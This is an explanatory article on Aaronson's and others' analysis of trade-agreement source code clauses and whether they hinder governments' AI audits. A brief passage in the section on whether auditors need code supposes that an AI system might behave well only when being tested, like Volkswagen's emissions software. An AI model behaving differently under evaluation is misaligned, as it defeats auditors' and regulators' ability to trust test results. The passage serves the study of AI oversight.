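# Susan Ariel Aaronson on trade agreements, source code and AI accountability

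## What the trade agreements say about source code, algorithms and AI

Susan Ariel Aaronson is a scholar of trade policy who studies how governments make rules for data and artificial intelligence (AI). She earned her doctorate in economic and business history at Johns Hopkins University in 1993. She is now a research professor at George Washington University, where she directs the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, and a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

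Much of Aaronson's work concerns digital trade chapters, the parts of trade agreements that cover data flows, software and online commerce. Many of these chapters contain a source code clause, which forbids governments to demand source code, the human-readable text of a program, as a condition of letting foreign software into their markets. The clause matters for AI governance because a regulator may want to read the source code to learn how an AI system reaches its decisions.

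### Why trade agreements cover software

Digital trade did not exist when the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) came into force in 1994, which The National Law Review lists among the stated reasons for replacing the agreement. Governments began adding digital trade provisions to their agreements in the 2000s, starting with one between Australia and Singapore in 2003. The United States then wrote extensive digital provisions into the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), signed in 2016, and into a later agreement with Mexico and Canada and another with Japan. According to *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade*, American negotiators concentrated on free data flows and on removing measures that large US technology companies saw as obstacles to their business, including the "forced transfer" of source code.

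Companies worry that governments will make them disclose source code as a condition of sale, which trade lawyers call a performance requirement. A firm that sells a program usually ships only the machine-readable version and keeps the source code secret, because a rival with the code could copy the product. If disclosure is required, the firm must either stay out of the market or hand over its main asset to a state that may have domestic competitors to help. Security rules have caused related friction. In 2017, the European Union, the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia used the World Trade Organization (WTO) to ask China what its cybersecurity law meant by "secure and controllable" products and services.

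Defenders of the clause still give the original reason for it. In *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, lists the protection of source code and algorithms among the most important binding commitments in the North American agreement because it shields intellectual property from forced disclosure.

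### The CPTPP: source code of mass-market software

The United States withdrew from the TPP in 2017, and the eleven remaining governments kept most of its text in a successor, the CPTPP. The British campaign group Open Rights Group reproduces the source code clause, Article 14.17, on its page *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (the CPTPP's full name). The wording matches the original TPP clause, as given in Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015).

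The first paragraph prohibits parties from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software, or products that contain it. It protects only software owned by "a person of another Party", so the article does not stop a government from demanding code from its own companies.

The rest of the article narrows the ban:

- It covers only "mass-market software" and products containing it. The article does not define the term. A chatbot that a company sells to the general public would probably count, and a credit-scoring model that a developer builds for one bank probably would not.
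- It leaves out software used for critical infrastructure.
- It does not touch terms about source code in commercially negotiated contracts, so a private buyer can still bargain for access.
- It lets a government require changes to source code where the software would otherwise break a law that is itself consistent with the agreement.
- It leaves patent applications and patent disputes alone.

The CPTPP's article on source code does not mention algorithms or specify when a regulator may obtain code for an investigation. A CPTPP government that wants to read the code of a mass-market product must either argue that its demand is not a condition of import, distribution, sale or use, or rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

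Official summaries can make the rule look wider than it is. Global Affairs Canada's *What does the CPTPP mean for electronic commerce?* tells businesses that the agreement prevents member governments from "demanding access to an enterprise's software source code", but that line does not mention mass-market software.

### The USMCA: algorithms, and an exception for regulators

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced NAFTA, and its digital trade chapter appears in full in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023). Article 19.16 keeps the core of the CPTPP ban but drops its main limits, the restriction to mass-market software and the carve-out for critical infrastructure. It also extends the ban to "an algorithm expressed in that source code". The chapter defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result.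 That covers almost any computational procedure, but Article 19.16 protects only algorithms that the source code expresses.

In exchange the negotiators added a regulator exception, the part of a source code clause that lets public authorities obtain code in stated circumstances. Its terms matter for everything that follows in the debate over AI:

- The demand must come from "a regulatory body or judicial authority".
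- The authority may require a company to "preserve and make available" the source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, to the regulatory body. The paragraph mentions no outside researchers or private auditors.
- The purpose must be "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding".
- Safeguards must protect the code against unauthorised disclosure, and a footnote adds that handing it over does not harm its status as a trade secret.

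The word "specific" is hard to interpret. The paragraph easily covers an agency that already suspects a lender's software of breaking the law, but a statute requiring every developer to file its code before release would look much more like the condition of sale that the first paragraph forbids. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab* argues that the article could impede AI regulation, though other lawyers dispute this. The text also does not mention model weights, the learned numbers that largely determine what a modern AI system does. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and weights as one possible result of the 2026 review.

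None of the chapter applies to government procurement. A public agency buying an AI system can therefore require access to the code in its contract, regardless of Article 19.16. ITIF considers this exemption one of the chapter's flaws. Public Citizen's *TPP Ecommerce Chapter Analysis* points out that the TPP's electronic commerce chapter also excluded procurement. The CPTPP kept that exclusion.

### DEPA: an article on AI, in softer language

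Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June 2020. It is a standalone agreement, without tariff schedules or other ordinary trade chapters, and its sixteen modules cover subjects such as electronic invoicing and digital identity. South Korea joined in May 2024 and Costa Rica in September 2026. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry lists eight applicants, including China and Canada, on its page *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*.

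DEPA has an article on AI, unlike the CPTPP's electronic commerce chapter and the USMCA's digital trade chapter. In Article 8.2 of the *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* text from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, the parties recognise the importance of ethical and governance frameworks for "trusted, safe and responsible" AI, and the benefit of aligning them internationally. They "shall endeavour to promote the adoption" of such frameworks and, in doing so, "shall endeavour to take into consideration" internationally recognised principles, including "explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values".

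"Shall endeavour" commits a government to try. A party that never passed an AI law, or passed one with no duty to explain automated decisions, could still plausibly claim to have tried. In *The digital-only trade agreements*, an analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, Emma Sävenborg (2022) found that most commitments in DEPA's newer fields are non-binding and centre on cooperation and dialogue. She still saw value in them, because governments that talk before they regulate are less likely to end up with incompatible rules.

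### How exceptions and disputes work

Each of the three agreements also contains general exceptions, which excuse breaches necessary for certain public aims. These exceptions come from the WTO, chiefly from Article XIV of its General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Those in Article XIV include measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, life or health, and to secure compliance with otherwise lawful rules, such as those on fraud, privacy and safety.

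A general exception is a defence for a government whose measure breaches the clause. The government must show that the measure serves a listed aim, is necessary for that aim, and is not applied as arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or as a disguised restriction on trade. An agency that acts within the terms of a regulator exception does not need this defence, because its conduct does not breach the clause. Suppose a country required the source code of every foreign hiring program to enforce its discrimination law. The aim would probably qualify, but necessity would be harder to show, because a complaining government could reply that testing the program's outputs would have worked as well.

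The source code clauses allow fewer exceptions than the rules on data flows. Article 19.11 of the USMCA lets a government restrict data transfers for any "legitimate public policy objective", subject to conditions. Article 19.16, on source code, has no such exception. If the regulator exception doesn't apply, a government's aim must be on the GATS list, or the government must invoke some other exception in the agreement.

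The three agreements incorporate the exceptions in slightly different ways. The TPP's exceptions chapter, reproduced in the World Trade Institute's *Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)* (2016), applies the first three exceptions in GATS Article XIV to electronic commerce, and the CPTPP kept this. The CPTPP clause is also subject to "non-conforming measures", existing or reserved national rules that each government lists in an annex. An annex to the USMCA's digital chapter confirms that Article 32.1 applies the public morals exception to the whole chapter. DEPA incorporates all of GATS Article XIV, along with the parallel WTO article on goods.

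Dispute settlement is the procedure through which one government can challenge another for breaking the agreement. Under DEPA, whose procedure is typical, the two governments first consult. If they have not settled the dispute after 60 days, the complaining government may ask for a tribunal of three arbitrators, which normally has 150 days to produce an initial report. If the losing government does not comply, the winner may demand compensation and then suspend benefits of equivalent value. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP and Article 19.16 of the USMCA are both binding, and governments can bring disputes over them under each agreement's own version of this procedure.

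An annex to the 2020 text of DEPA removed four articles from dispute settlement, including those on cryptography, cross-border data flows and data localisation (rules that make firms keep data on local servers). According to New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, a protocol in force since March 2024 has reinforced the enforceability of key rules. The annex did not remove the AI article, Article 8.2, so in principle one party could bring a case under it, but this would achieve little. As Sävenborg explains, a provision is enforceable only if it is open to dispute and its language is precise and commits the parties, and the language of Article 8.2 does not meet that standard.

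In *Building trust in digital trade will require a rethink of trade policy-making*, which appeared in 2023 in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*, Aaronson observes that governments have few disputes or shared norms to guide them when rules on data flows conflict with domestic policy. She warns that without clearer guidance, the exceptions could become the rule.

### Aaronson's table of seven agreements

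The same article compares seven agreements in a table that Andrew Kraskewicz compiled with Aaronson. Besides the three above, it covers the US–Japan Digital Trade Agreement, the Australia–Singapore Digital Economy Agreement, the EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement and the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a pact among Asia-Pacific countries that include China. Three of its rows bear on the disclosure of technology and data:

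| Agreement | Bans demands for source code and/or algorithms | Bans data localisation | Bans forced disclosure of encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Yes, source code only | Yes | No |
| US–Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| USMCA | Yes | Yes | No |
| DEPA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia–Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU–UK | Yes, source code only | Yes | No |
| RCEP | No | No | No |

The source code entries for the CPTPP and the USMCA match the treaty texts, but the entry for DEPA is wrong because DEPA contains no source code clause. An independent list of DEPA's modules in *The DEPA at work* (Honey, 2021) includes customs duties, non-discrimination and cryptography under the treatment of digital products, but no rule on source code.

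The mistake probably comes from Article 3.4, which covers products that use cryptography, the techniques that keep data secret or protect it from tampering. It bars governments from requiring a manufacturer or supplier to hand over proprietary information, such as a private key or an "algorithm specification", as a condition of sale. The row's full heading is about "performance requirements such as sharing source code and/or algorithms", which on a generous reading includes the requirements that Article 3.4 bans. But the article protects only information that "relates to the cryptography in the product", and it applies to goods designed for commercial use. It would not protect the method an AI system uses to rank job applicants. The table also has a separate row for encryption, where DEPA is already marked "Yes".

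Aaronson also writes that all seven agreements prohibit data localisation, but her table correctly shows that RCEP does not. She describes the data-flow rules in every agreement except RCEP as binding and subject to dispute settlement, although the 2020 annex had excluded DEPA's rules from it.

Correcting the DEPA entry lowers her count of agreements that restrict demands for source code or algorithms from six of seven to five. Her broader observation that such bans have become common in digital trade agreements still holds. The correction matters more for countries now deciding what to sign, because under the 2020 text a government can join DEPA and its AI article without accepting a source code clause. However, DEPA's three founders also belong to the CPTPP, and DEPA leaves their obligations under existing agreements in place.

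## Aaronson's argument: open data flows, but more transparency about AI

Aaronson wants data to move freely across borders and AI developers to disclose more about the systems they build with it. Many digital trade chapters combine a rule on free data flows, which helps with the first aim, with a source code clause, which may hinder the second. She pointed to this conflict in a 2018 article on American proposals for a new NAFTA. Her later work on trade is mostly about data.

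### The 2018 articles

In January 2018, the United States, Canada and Mexico were renegotiating NAFTA, and the eleven CPTPP governments had not yet signed their agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence is Trade Policy's New Frontier* (2018), Aaronson described the CPTPP's ban on source code demands without criticising it. She wrote that the agreement's data rules reflected "a shared view among the 11 parties" that governments should not be able to demand proprietary information. Her summary was loose, since the clause protects only the source code of mass-market software.

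She hoped the NAFTA talks would also deal with the harm AI can do. The talks gave North America a chance, she wrote, to encourage the data flows that AI needs while protecting citizens from "misuse or unethical use of algorithms". She thought Canada should lead, given its commitment to human rights and its strength in machine learning. For comparison, she cited European Union law, which lets people opt out of advertisements that algorithms tailor to them, contest significant decisions that algorithms make, and appeal for human intervention.

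Three months later she was more critical. The United States had proposed that the new NAFTA ban mandatory disclosure of algorithms as well as source code. In *Data Minefield*, Aaronson (2018) wrote that the United States wanted to spare its firms from disclosure even where Canada or Mexico required it for a good reason, such as stopping companies from using algorithms to discriminate, spread disinformation or weaken people's control over their personal information. She concluded that the United States was using trade rules to "protect" its comparative advantage in AI. She put the word in quotation marks, apparently to suggest protectionism, which trade agreements are supposed to restrain.

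In the same article, she argued that the public cannot judge whether an algorithm is unethical, discriminatory or manipulative without information about how firms use algorithms and data. She said policy makers also need this information to write effective rules. She suspected that most users did not know that trade agreements govern AI, and she took opinion polls as a sign that they would want better disclosure if they knew.

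Despite the proposed ban, Aaronson argued, governments could still invoke the general exceptions to protect their citizens. But she thought policy makers would need "greater clarity about how and when they can take these steps". By her account, a government that orders a company to disclose an algorithm may be breaking the agreement, and must then rely on an exception with uncertain limits.

She criticized an American negotiating position, and the final agreement, the USMCA, was milder. It kept the ban on demands for algorithms but added the exception for regulators, which covers at least some of the cases that worried her, such as an investigation into a discriminatory algorithm.

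Aaronson thought the European Union had the most balanced approach of the three big digital markets, because it recognised that people must trust AI before they will use it. She also reported a dispute over what European law requires. Some scholars held that companies must tell people that an algorithm is in use, but need not explain to the average citizen how it works. If they were right, even the approach she preferred would leave much of an AI system's reasoning hidden.

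### Why she is ambivalent about trade agreements

Over the next few years, Aaronson kept arguing that data rules and accountability belong together. In *The Trump administration's approach to artificial intelligence is not that smart*, an opinion article published during the first Trump administration, she wrote that no country could govern AI alone, and that countries would need compatible data policies and would have to hold firms accountable for misusing data. But in the 2023 *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* article that contains her table of seven agreements, she called herself "deeply ambivalent" about using trade agreements to govern data.

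One reason is that trade negotiators are used to dealing with sales, and much of the data crossing borders is not sold. In *Data Is Different* (2018), Aaronson cited a US Department of Commerce study that sorted cross-border data flows into four types. Only one type involves a buyer paying a seller a market price. The others are non-commercial traffic such as military communications, data that related businesses exchange without charge, and free services such as email and search.

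The same dataset can be a company's asset, a security risk and a public good, which for Aaronson means something that governments should provide and regulate. Many researchers can use the same climate records without depleting them, so society may gain most if the holder shares them widely. An agreement that treats the records mainly as a commercial asset could miss this benefit. Aaronson complained in 2023 that policy makers had not worked out how to encourage such sharing.

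Her third reason is that people may benefit from services that use their data, but they "cannot manage, control, exchange or account for it". Her 2018 paper gives the example of Zimbabwe, whose government agreed to send a database of its citizens' faces to the Chinese company CloudWalk, which wanted a wider range of faces to improve its recognition software. The government said it wanted to improve public safety, but Aaronson noted that it could also use the system to watch its citizens more closely. A rule that lets data flow freely doesn't help people in this position unless another law protects them.

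Finally, governments negotiate trade agreements in secret, which makes it harder to build public trust. Aaronson reported that critics believe this secrecy helps negotiators serve special interests such as the large digital platforms, while defenders believe it helps them resist such interests. She did not take a side, but she argued that how governments respond to citizens' concerns matters as much as the rules they write.

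Despite these doubts, she saw a use for trade agreements, which she called "commitment devices". They set out for governments and companies how nations may trade and when a nation may break the rules. In November 2023, the Financial Times column *Why AI and data might not belong in trade deals* described her case as "strongly conflicted". It first gave the practical argument in favour, which is that trade deals bind governments and provide for arbitration, while bodies such as the OECD produce only softer guidelines.

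### The case for transparency

Aaronson gives her fullest account of why AI needs more openness in *Data Disquiet* (2024), a study of the data behind chatbots built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. She opens with an Air Canada customer who asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply after booking, but the airline then refused him the discount. He had kept a screenshot, and a Canadian tribunal ordered a partial refund. The screenshot helped settle who should pay, but it could not show why the chatbot had given the wrong advice.

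Aaronson's argument starts from the fact that many AI systems are proprietary, so their developers do not reveal their algorithms, models or data sources. Outsiders therefore cannot test a system by rebuilding it, which is how scientists normally check one another's work, and few organisations would have the computing power, staff and data to try. The public must rely on what developers say about how their systems work and how reliable they are.

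Aaronson's case centers on data provenance, a record of where data came from and how it has changed since, which she compares to a chain of custody. She wants such records because researchers trace many chatbot errors to faults in the training data or to assumptions in the model. People outside a company cannot tell whether its data is accurate, complete and representative unless they know what it contains. She cites an analysis by *The Washington Post* of one Google dataset, in which the largest sources were a patent database, Wikipedia and a subscription library. She found that the public generally knows very little about datasets that developers collect by web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites.

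She concludes that governments should give developers incentives to be more transparent and accountable about how they assemble their data. *How to Regulate AI?* describes one of her proposals on the website of TRAILS, a research institute on trustworthy AI that she helps to lead. Congress could require the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to write rules on the data behind AI. She reasons that investors need to know how a company acquires and uses data, because poor data puts their money at risk.

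She returned to the point in her 2025 paper *Talking to a Brick Wall*. An extract on the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's website describes trust in AI as an elusive goal, especially when developers keep their models closed or only partly open. Users then struggle to judge whether a model is reliable or fair.

If trust depends on disclosure, and companies will not disclose enough voluntarily, governments may have to compel them. A source code clause that forbids governments to demand source code or algorithms removes one way of doing so. But Aaronson discusses trade agreements in *Data Disquiet* because of a different problem, web scraping. Developers scrape websites all over the world, so a government that wants to regulate scraping must deal with the free flow of data, which trade agreements already govern.

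Aaronson mostly wants to know where the training data came from and whether it represents the people it affects. Article 19.16 of the USMCA protects source code and the algorithms expressed in it, so on its face it would not stop a government from requiring developers to publish a list of their data sources. The article is more of an obstacle when a regulator wants to know how a system turns data into a decision, because the answer may be partly in the code.

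### How explicit she is about the conflict

Aaronson's published claim that source code clauses obstruct AI oversight is brief and tentative. It rests mainly on the passage in *Data Minefield*, where she wrote about "transparency" in general and did not discuss audits. She was also describing what the United States wanted from a negotiation, before there was a final text.

By November 2018 the three governments had agreed on the USMCA, but Aaronson did not repeat the criticism in *Data Is Different*. She reported the source code bans in the CPTPP and the USMCA neutrally. A chart in the paper even lists sharing source code and algorithms among the ways governments restrict information flows, and places "disclosure of algorithms" under measures that protect local businesses. Yet she also wrote that the market for data is opaque and that governments should respond with policies that promote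 transparency and accountability.

These positions are compatible if a government's reason for demanding an algorithm matters. It might want to help a local competitor copy the algorithm, which is the protectionism the clauses were written to prevent, or to find out whether the algorithm discriminates, which is the oversight Aaronson wants. But both demands can look the same from outside, and she does not offer a test for telling them apart.

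Aaronson is more concerned about protectionism in *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024). She uses "AI nationalism" to mean policies that hamper foreign AI, whether or not a government intends this. Her opening examples include China and Russia, which require foreign suppliers of some technologies to reveal their source code. She notes in one footnote that source code disclosure has "recently become a trade issue", and in another that her analysis does not cover source code or algorithms.

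The same paper reports that in 2024 the US Trade Representative objected that drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not adequately protect proprietary information when companies had to disclose source code to the authorities. The complaint was about safeguards, and it did not deny that regulators might sometimes need the code. Aaronson said only that the American position on AI regulation as a trade barrier had become "muddier". The journal version, *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025), shortened the passage to a remark that the United States had noted that AI regulation could distort trade.

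Aaronson's work therefore supports the claim that governments have good reasons to demand information about AI, and that a ban on such demands may leave them unsure of what they can require. Citing her for the stronger claim that trade agreements prohibit AI audits overstates her position.

### The American reversal at the WTO

In October 2023, during WTO negotiations among about 90 governments on rules for electronic commerce, the United States withdrew its support for proposals it had made in 2019 on data flows, data localisation and source code. *Implications of the US Withdrawal of Support*, a page from the Washington think tank CEPR, quotes the official explanation that many countries were re-examining their approaches to "data and source code" and that the United States wanted to leave "enough policy space for those debates to unfold". Policy space is the freedom to regulate without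 breaking a treaty. The withdrawal gave Aaronson a chance to say whether the rules or that freedom mattered more to her.

Aaronson opposed the decision in a December 2023 article in *Fortune*, which is also on the TRAILS website. She called the reversal "a mistake" and argued that the United States could regulate Big Tech "without disrupting the cross-border data flows" on which its economy depends. She pointed out that American governments had supported free data flows since 1997, and that allies would now wonder whether they could rely on Washington. She also thought that openness had helped American AI companies and exposed them to foreign competitors such as TikTok.

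Aaronson's argument for open data flows in the *Fortune* article does not commit her to a ban on source code demands, so it fits with her concern about secrecy. The article does not mention source code, which governments can treat separately from data flows. A government can let a company move data abroad and still require it to explain its algorithm to a regulator. It can also drop the source code clause and keep the rule on data flows.

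She even presents free data flows as a way to make AI more trustworthy. She argues that chatbots make mistakes partly because scraped data is biased and incomplete, and that developers can improve them only with more and better data from more countries. She developed this point two months later in *Americans Benefit From WTO Rules Governing the Free Flow of Data* (2024). About 40 per cent of Africans used the internet, compared with 80 to 90 per cent of people in Europe and the Americas, so scraped data leaves many people out. But a rule on data flows would help only with data that already exists, and people who have never been online have left little data to transfer.

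The 2024 article is harder to reconcile with her earlier criticism. She wrote it in reply to Lori Wallach and Daniel Rangel, who had defended the reversal by arguing that the WTO proposals could constrain domestic policy, including AI oversight. Aaronson acknowledged that the withdrawn proposals covered source code as well as data, but answered that the United States would not "in any way lose the ability to preserve its policy space", because every trade agreement contains exceptions. She argued that governments could regulate at home and negotiate abroad at the same time.

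In a later paper, *A difficult balance*, Aaronson returned to the reversal and examined how American officials had come to see free data flows as a security risk. After its withdrawal at the WTO, the government issued executive orders restricting the sale and transfer of some data to China and other adversaries. The security concern gave Washington another reason to want policy space, besides regulating large technology companies.

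Her reply to Wallach and Rangel depends on how well the exceptions work, and she had expressed doubts about them before. In 2018 she wrote that governments needed more clarity about when they could use exceptions to protect citizens from algorithms. By 2023 her main worry was that governments would use vague exceptions too freely. Vagueness can also deter governments from using them. A smaller country may give up a disclosure rule to avoid a dispute it could lose, even where a large country might demand the algorithm and defend itself later.

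## Do source code clauses stop governments from auditing AI?

Aaronson warned that trade rules could leave governments unsure what they may demand from AI companies, but she did not work out which AI audits a source code clause would block. In an AI audit, a regulator or an independent party checks a system against a law or standard. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam and Emily Jones of the University of Oxford have studied the question most closely, and both think the clauses go too far. Defenders of the clauses include Washington think tanks, the technology industry and governments that have signed them.

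### The critics' case

Trade agreements do not define "source code", so Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, applied the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which gives undefined terms their ordinary meaning. She concluded that, even in agreements that do not mention algorithms, source code includes any algorithm written in a programming language, whether by a person or a machine. She also included application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software sends a system inputs and receives its outputs, because developers write these in code too.

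On this reading, the ban covers much of what an auditor might use, so whether governments can audit AI depends largely on the exceptions. The USMCA's regulator exception applies to a "specific" investigation or proceeding, which Irion takes to mean case-by-case enforcement once a system is in use. It would not cover a law requiring every high-risk system to pass a code inspection before sale. The exception is also available only to public authorities, not to the academics, journalists and independent experts who examine algorithms.

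Jones (2023) pointed out in *Digital disruption* that AI companies already cite trade secrets to resist audits at home. In *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) argued that source code clauses give companies too little benefit to justify weakening oversight. They wrote that the governments that force companies to disclose code have not signed the clauses, and that a company can sue under trade secrets law but normally cannot enforce a clause itself. Irion is one of the brief's eight authors, so it extends her argument and does not independently confirm it.

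Their point about who signs has since weakened. Jones had listed India among the countries whose disclosure rules the clauses target, and in early 2026 India and the European Union released the text of an agreement that contains such a clause. But critics can also cite this agreement. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance* warns that the agreement's exceptions are mostly reactive and may leave Indian regulators unable to audit algorithms proactively.

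### The case for the clauses

Defenders of source code clauses mainly want to stop forced disclosure. In *Reinforce, Don’t Reopen* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Diego Marroquín Bitar praises the USMCA for barring governments from demanding proprietary code as a condition of doing business. He argues that reopening the digital chapter would create uncertainty for companies that have built their operations around it. He does not discuss audits, though he suggests a side letter on AI governance.

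Marroquín Bitar also criticises a Mexican tax rule, due to take effect in April 2026, that requires companies to give the government permanent, real-time access to platform data. The law includes a promise that officials will use the data only for tax purposes, but no published safeguards or independent oversight. A source code clause would not stop the rule, because the rule concerns data, but the rule helps explain why a company might want a treaty to limit what officials can demand.

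ITIF's *Comments to USTR Regarding the Trade Agreement* (2025), a submission to the US Trade Representative, argues that American technology companies depend on source code protection and other rules to expand abroad. It adds that strong digital trade rules discourage other governments from discriminating against these companies. It cites the EU's Digital Markets Act as an example of such discrimination, because the act places special duties on seven large companies, five of them American.

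Irion's own article contains a good argument for keeping the exceptions narrow. She quotes a 2019 OECD paper that reported concerns about governments using registration, certification and approval procedures to obtain sensitive information, including source code. A pre-market AI check would be such a procedure. A broad exception for certification could therefore bring back the practice the clause was written to end, unless it strictly limited who could see the code and what they could do with it.

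Jones reports that the legal scholar Neha Mishra thinks the exceptions in trade agreements give governments enough room to regulate AI. Mishra also expects trade tribunals to struggle to tell legitimate rules from protectionist ones while the technology and the policies are unsettled.

### A hiring system under Article 19.16

Suppose a Canadian regulator suspects that software that ranks job applicants discriminates against women. American companies make most of the software, so Article 19.16 of the USMCA applies.

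The regulator might first want the source code of every hiring system before it goes on sale. Article 19.16 most likely bars this, because filing the code would be a condition of sale. The regulator could argue that each review is a "specific" examination, which the exception permits, but Irion's narrower reading is more convincing because the word would exclude almost nothing if it covered routine checks of every product. Canada could still demand code from its own developers, but it would have to rely on the general exceptions to demand it from American ones.

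If the regulator instead opens an investigation into one developer, Article 19.16 allows it to demand that developer's code, provided that it guards against unauthorised disclosure. It could also demand the model weights. If the weights count as part of an algorithm expressed in source code, the regulator exception covers them. Otherwise, the ban doesn't apply to them. The same investigation would have a weaker legal basis under the CPTPP, which has no regulator exception.

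Finally, the regulator could audit the system without its code. It could send the system thousands of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and require the developer to report how often the system selects men and women. The ban does not cover output statistics. It very probably does not cover the test access either, although Irion argues that the clauses protect APIs from government demands. She seems to treat access to an interface as access to the code behind it. But people use websites every day without seeing their source code, and Irion herself describes API testing as a way to examine a system without its code. Her objection would be stronger if a law made developers hand over the interface's own code. Jones and colleagues share her worry and recommend that future treaties expressly exclude APIs from the ban.

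Article 19.16 therefore only slightly hinders a regulator that wants to know whether a hiring system discriminates, but it is a large obstacle to reading every system's code in advance.

### Weights and training data

Jones and colleagues learned from computer scientists that the field has no settled definition of source code. They concluded that the term might reasonably include algorithms, training data and datasets. Including training data is doubtful under the USMCA, because it defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps, and data such as a collection of old job applications doesn't fit that definition.

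Weights are a harder case, and a tribunal could decide either way on whether Article 19.16 protects them. Together with the program that runs them, weights determine every step of the calculation, so a company could argue that they are part of the algorithm. But developers usually store weights in separate files, and the article protects only an algorithm "expressed in" the source code.

Under a footnote in the agreement between the United Kingdom and Ukraine, the ban covers an algorithm embedded in source code, but not the same algorithm "in any other form, including in prose". A British regulator could therefore ask a Ukrainian developer to explain in writing how its system ranks applicants. The USMCA has no such footnote, but its phrase about algorithms "expressed in that source code" suggests the same exception. This limits Aaronson's concern, because a company can explain how it uses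 algorithms without disclosing its code.

### Whether auditors need the code

Irion concedes that many audits do not need source code. She thinks reading it is most useful in a targeted search for the cause of a known problem, and gives the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them, and researchers later found the code responsible. An AI system might also behave well only when someone is testing it. However, the Volkswagen case was an investigation of a particular company, which the USMCA exception permits.

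Jones and colleagues argue that a thorough audit may need a model's weights and internal calculations, as well as the training methods, code and data, and the results of the developer's own tests. They warn that black-box testing, in which the auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs, is less rigorous and can lead the public to trust a system that does not deserve it. They acknowledge that experts disagree about how much access is enough, and that nobody yet knows what an effective audit of a large general-purpose model would involve. They see this uncertainty as a reason not to write restrictions into treaties now.

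Most items on their list are not source code in the usual sense, so a government might be able to demand them without breaching the clause. Their argument against black-box testing therefore only partly counts against source code clauses.

### Private auditors

The USMCA exception covers only public authorities, so it would not protect a law requiring foreign developers to open their code to a private auditing firm. It is less clear whether a regulator could share code it had obtained with a private expert working on its behalf. The article requires safeguards against unauthorised disclosure but does not mention contractors.

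Some governments expect private firms to do much of the auditing. Britain has tried to build an AI assurance industry, and the European Union uses notified bodies, independent organisations that it authorises to check products against its rules.

Newer agreements have wider exceptions. The one between the United Kingdom and Ukraine drops the word "specific" and adds "a designated conformity assessment body" to the list of those who may demand code. Jones and colleagues welcome this because it allows checks before sale. But the agreement does not define the phrase, and Jones and colleagues are unsure whether private AI auditors would qualify. The exception also does not help trade unions, consumer groups or people who take a dispute to arbitration. The brief proposes covering any conformity assessment carried out "by or on behalf of" a regulator or court. This would place little burden on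 companies if the auditors had to keep the code as secret as the regulator does.

### Whether the general exceptions would save a law

A government that demanded code outside the regulator exception would have to prove that a general exception applied. Irion thinks the lack of agreed international standards for AI makes this riskier, because the government cannot point to a common rule that it is following. Jones and colleagues cite the legal scholars Mitchell, Let and Tang, who advise regulators to demand source code only in exceptional situations. They say the system should pose a high risk to public morals, public order, life or health, and the government should specify how much protection it wants.

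In the hiring example, Canada would struggle to show that it needed the code of every system. Its law would have a better chance if it covered only high-risk systems and required code only when other tests had failed. Irion also thinks a risk-based law fits the exceptions better than a broad one.

On this question, Aaronson's 2018 complaint that governments needed more clarity about the exceptions has the most support. A government can guess which laws would survive a challenge, but it cannot be sure before it passes them.

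### How a trade commitment changed the EU's AI Act

The best evidence that a source code clause has influenced an AI law comes from the European Commission. In a 2022 freedom of information request, *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs*, Irion asked the Commission's trade department for documents on source code, algorithms and AI, and the request partly succeeded. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi then used Commission documents that Irion had obtained, apparently through this request, in a 2023 Euractiv report, *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*.

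A trade newsletter, in Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, quotes the details. On 9 April 2021, shortly before the Commission proposed the AI Act, trade officials asked their colleagues in digital policy to bring the draft into line with the EU–UK trade agreement. The draft gave "full" access to source code to notified bodies and to market surveillance authorities, the public agencies that police products already on sale. The trade officials asked for three changes:

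- The draft should no longer refer to "full" access.
- Notified bodies should get the code only to assess whether a high-risk system conforms to the Act.
- Notified bodies and public authorities should have to keep the code confidential.

The Commission made all the changes before it published its proposal later that month.

This supports Aaronson's concern, since a trade commitment narrowed an AI law even though no foreign government had brought a case. But the effect was modest, because public authorities kept access to source code, as did notified bodies, which check some systems before sale. The trade officials evidently thought the agreement left room for such checks. They may have been relying on a paragraph in Article 207 of the EU–UK agreement, which confirms that the general exceptions apply to certification procedures.

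Jones and colleagues write that the EU "had to reduce the scope of its regulatory ambitions" to respect its trade commitments. The evidence shows only that officials chose cautious wording. No tribunal had ruled that the original draft broke the agreement, and companies would probably have wanted a duty of confidentiality anyway.

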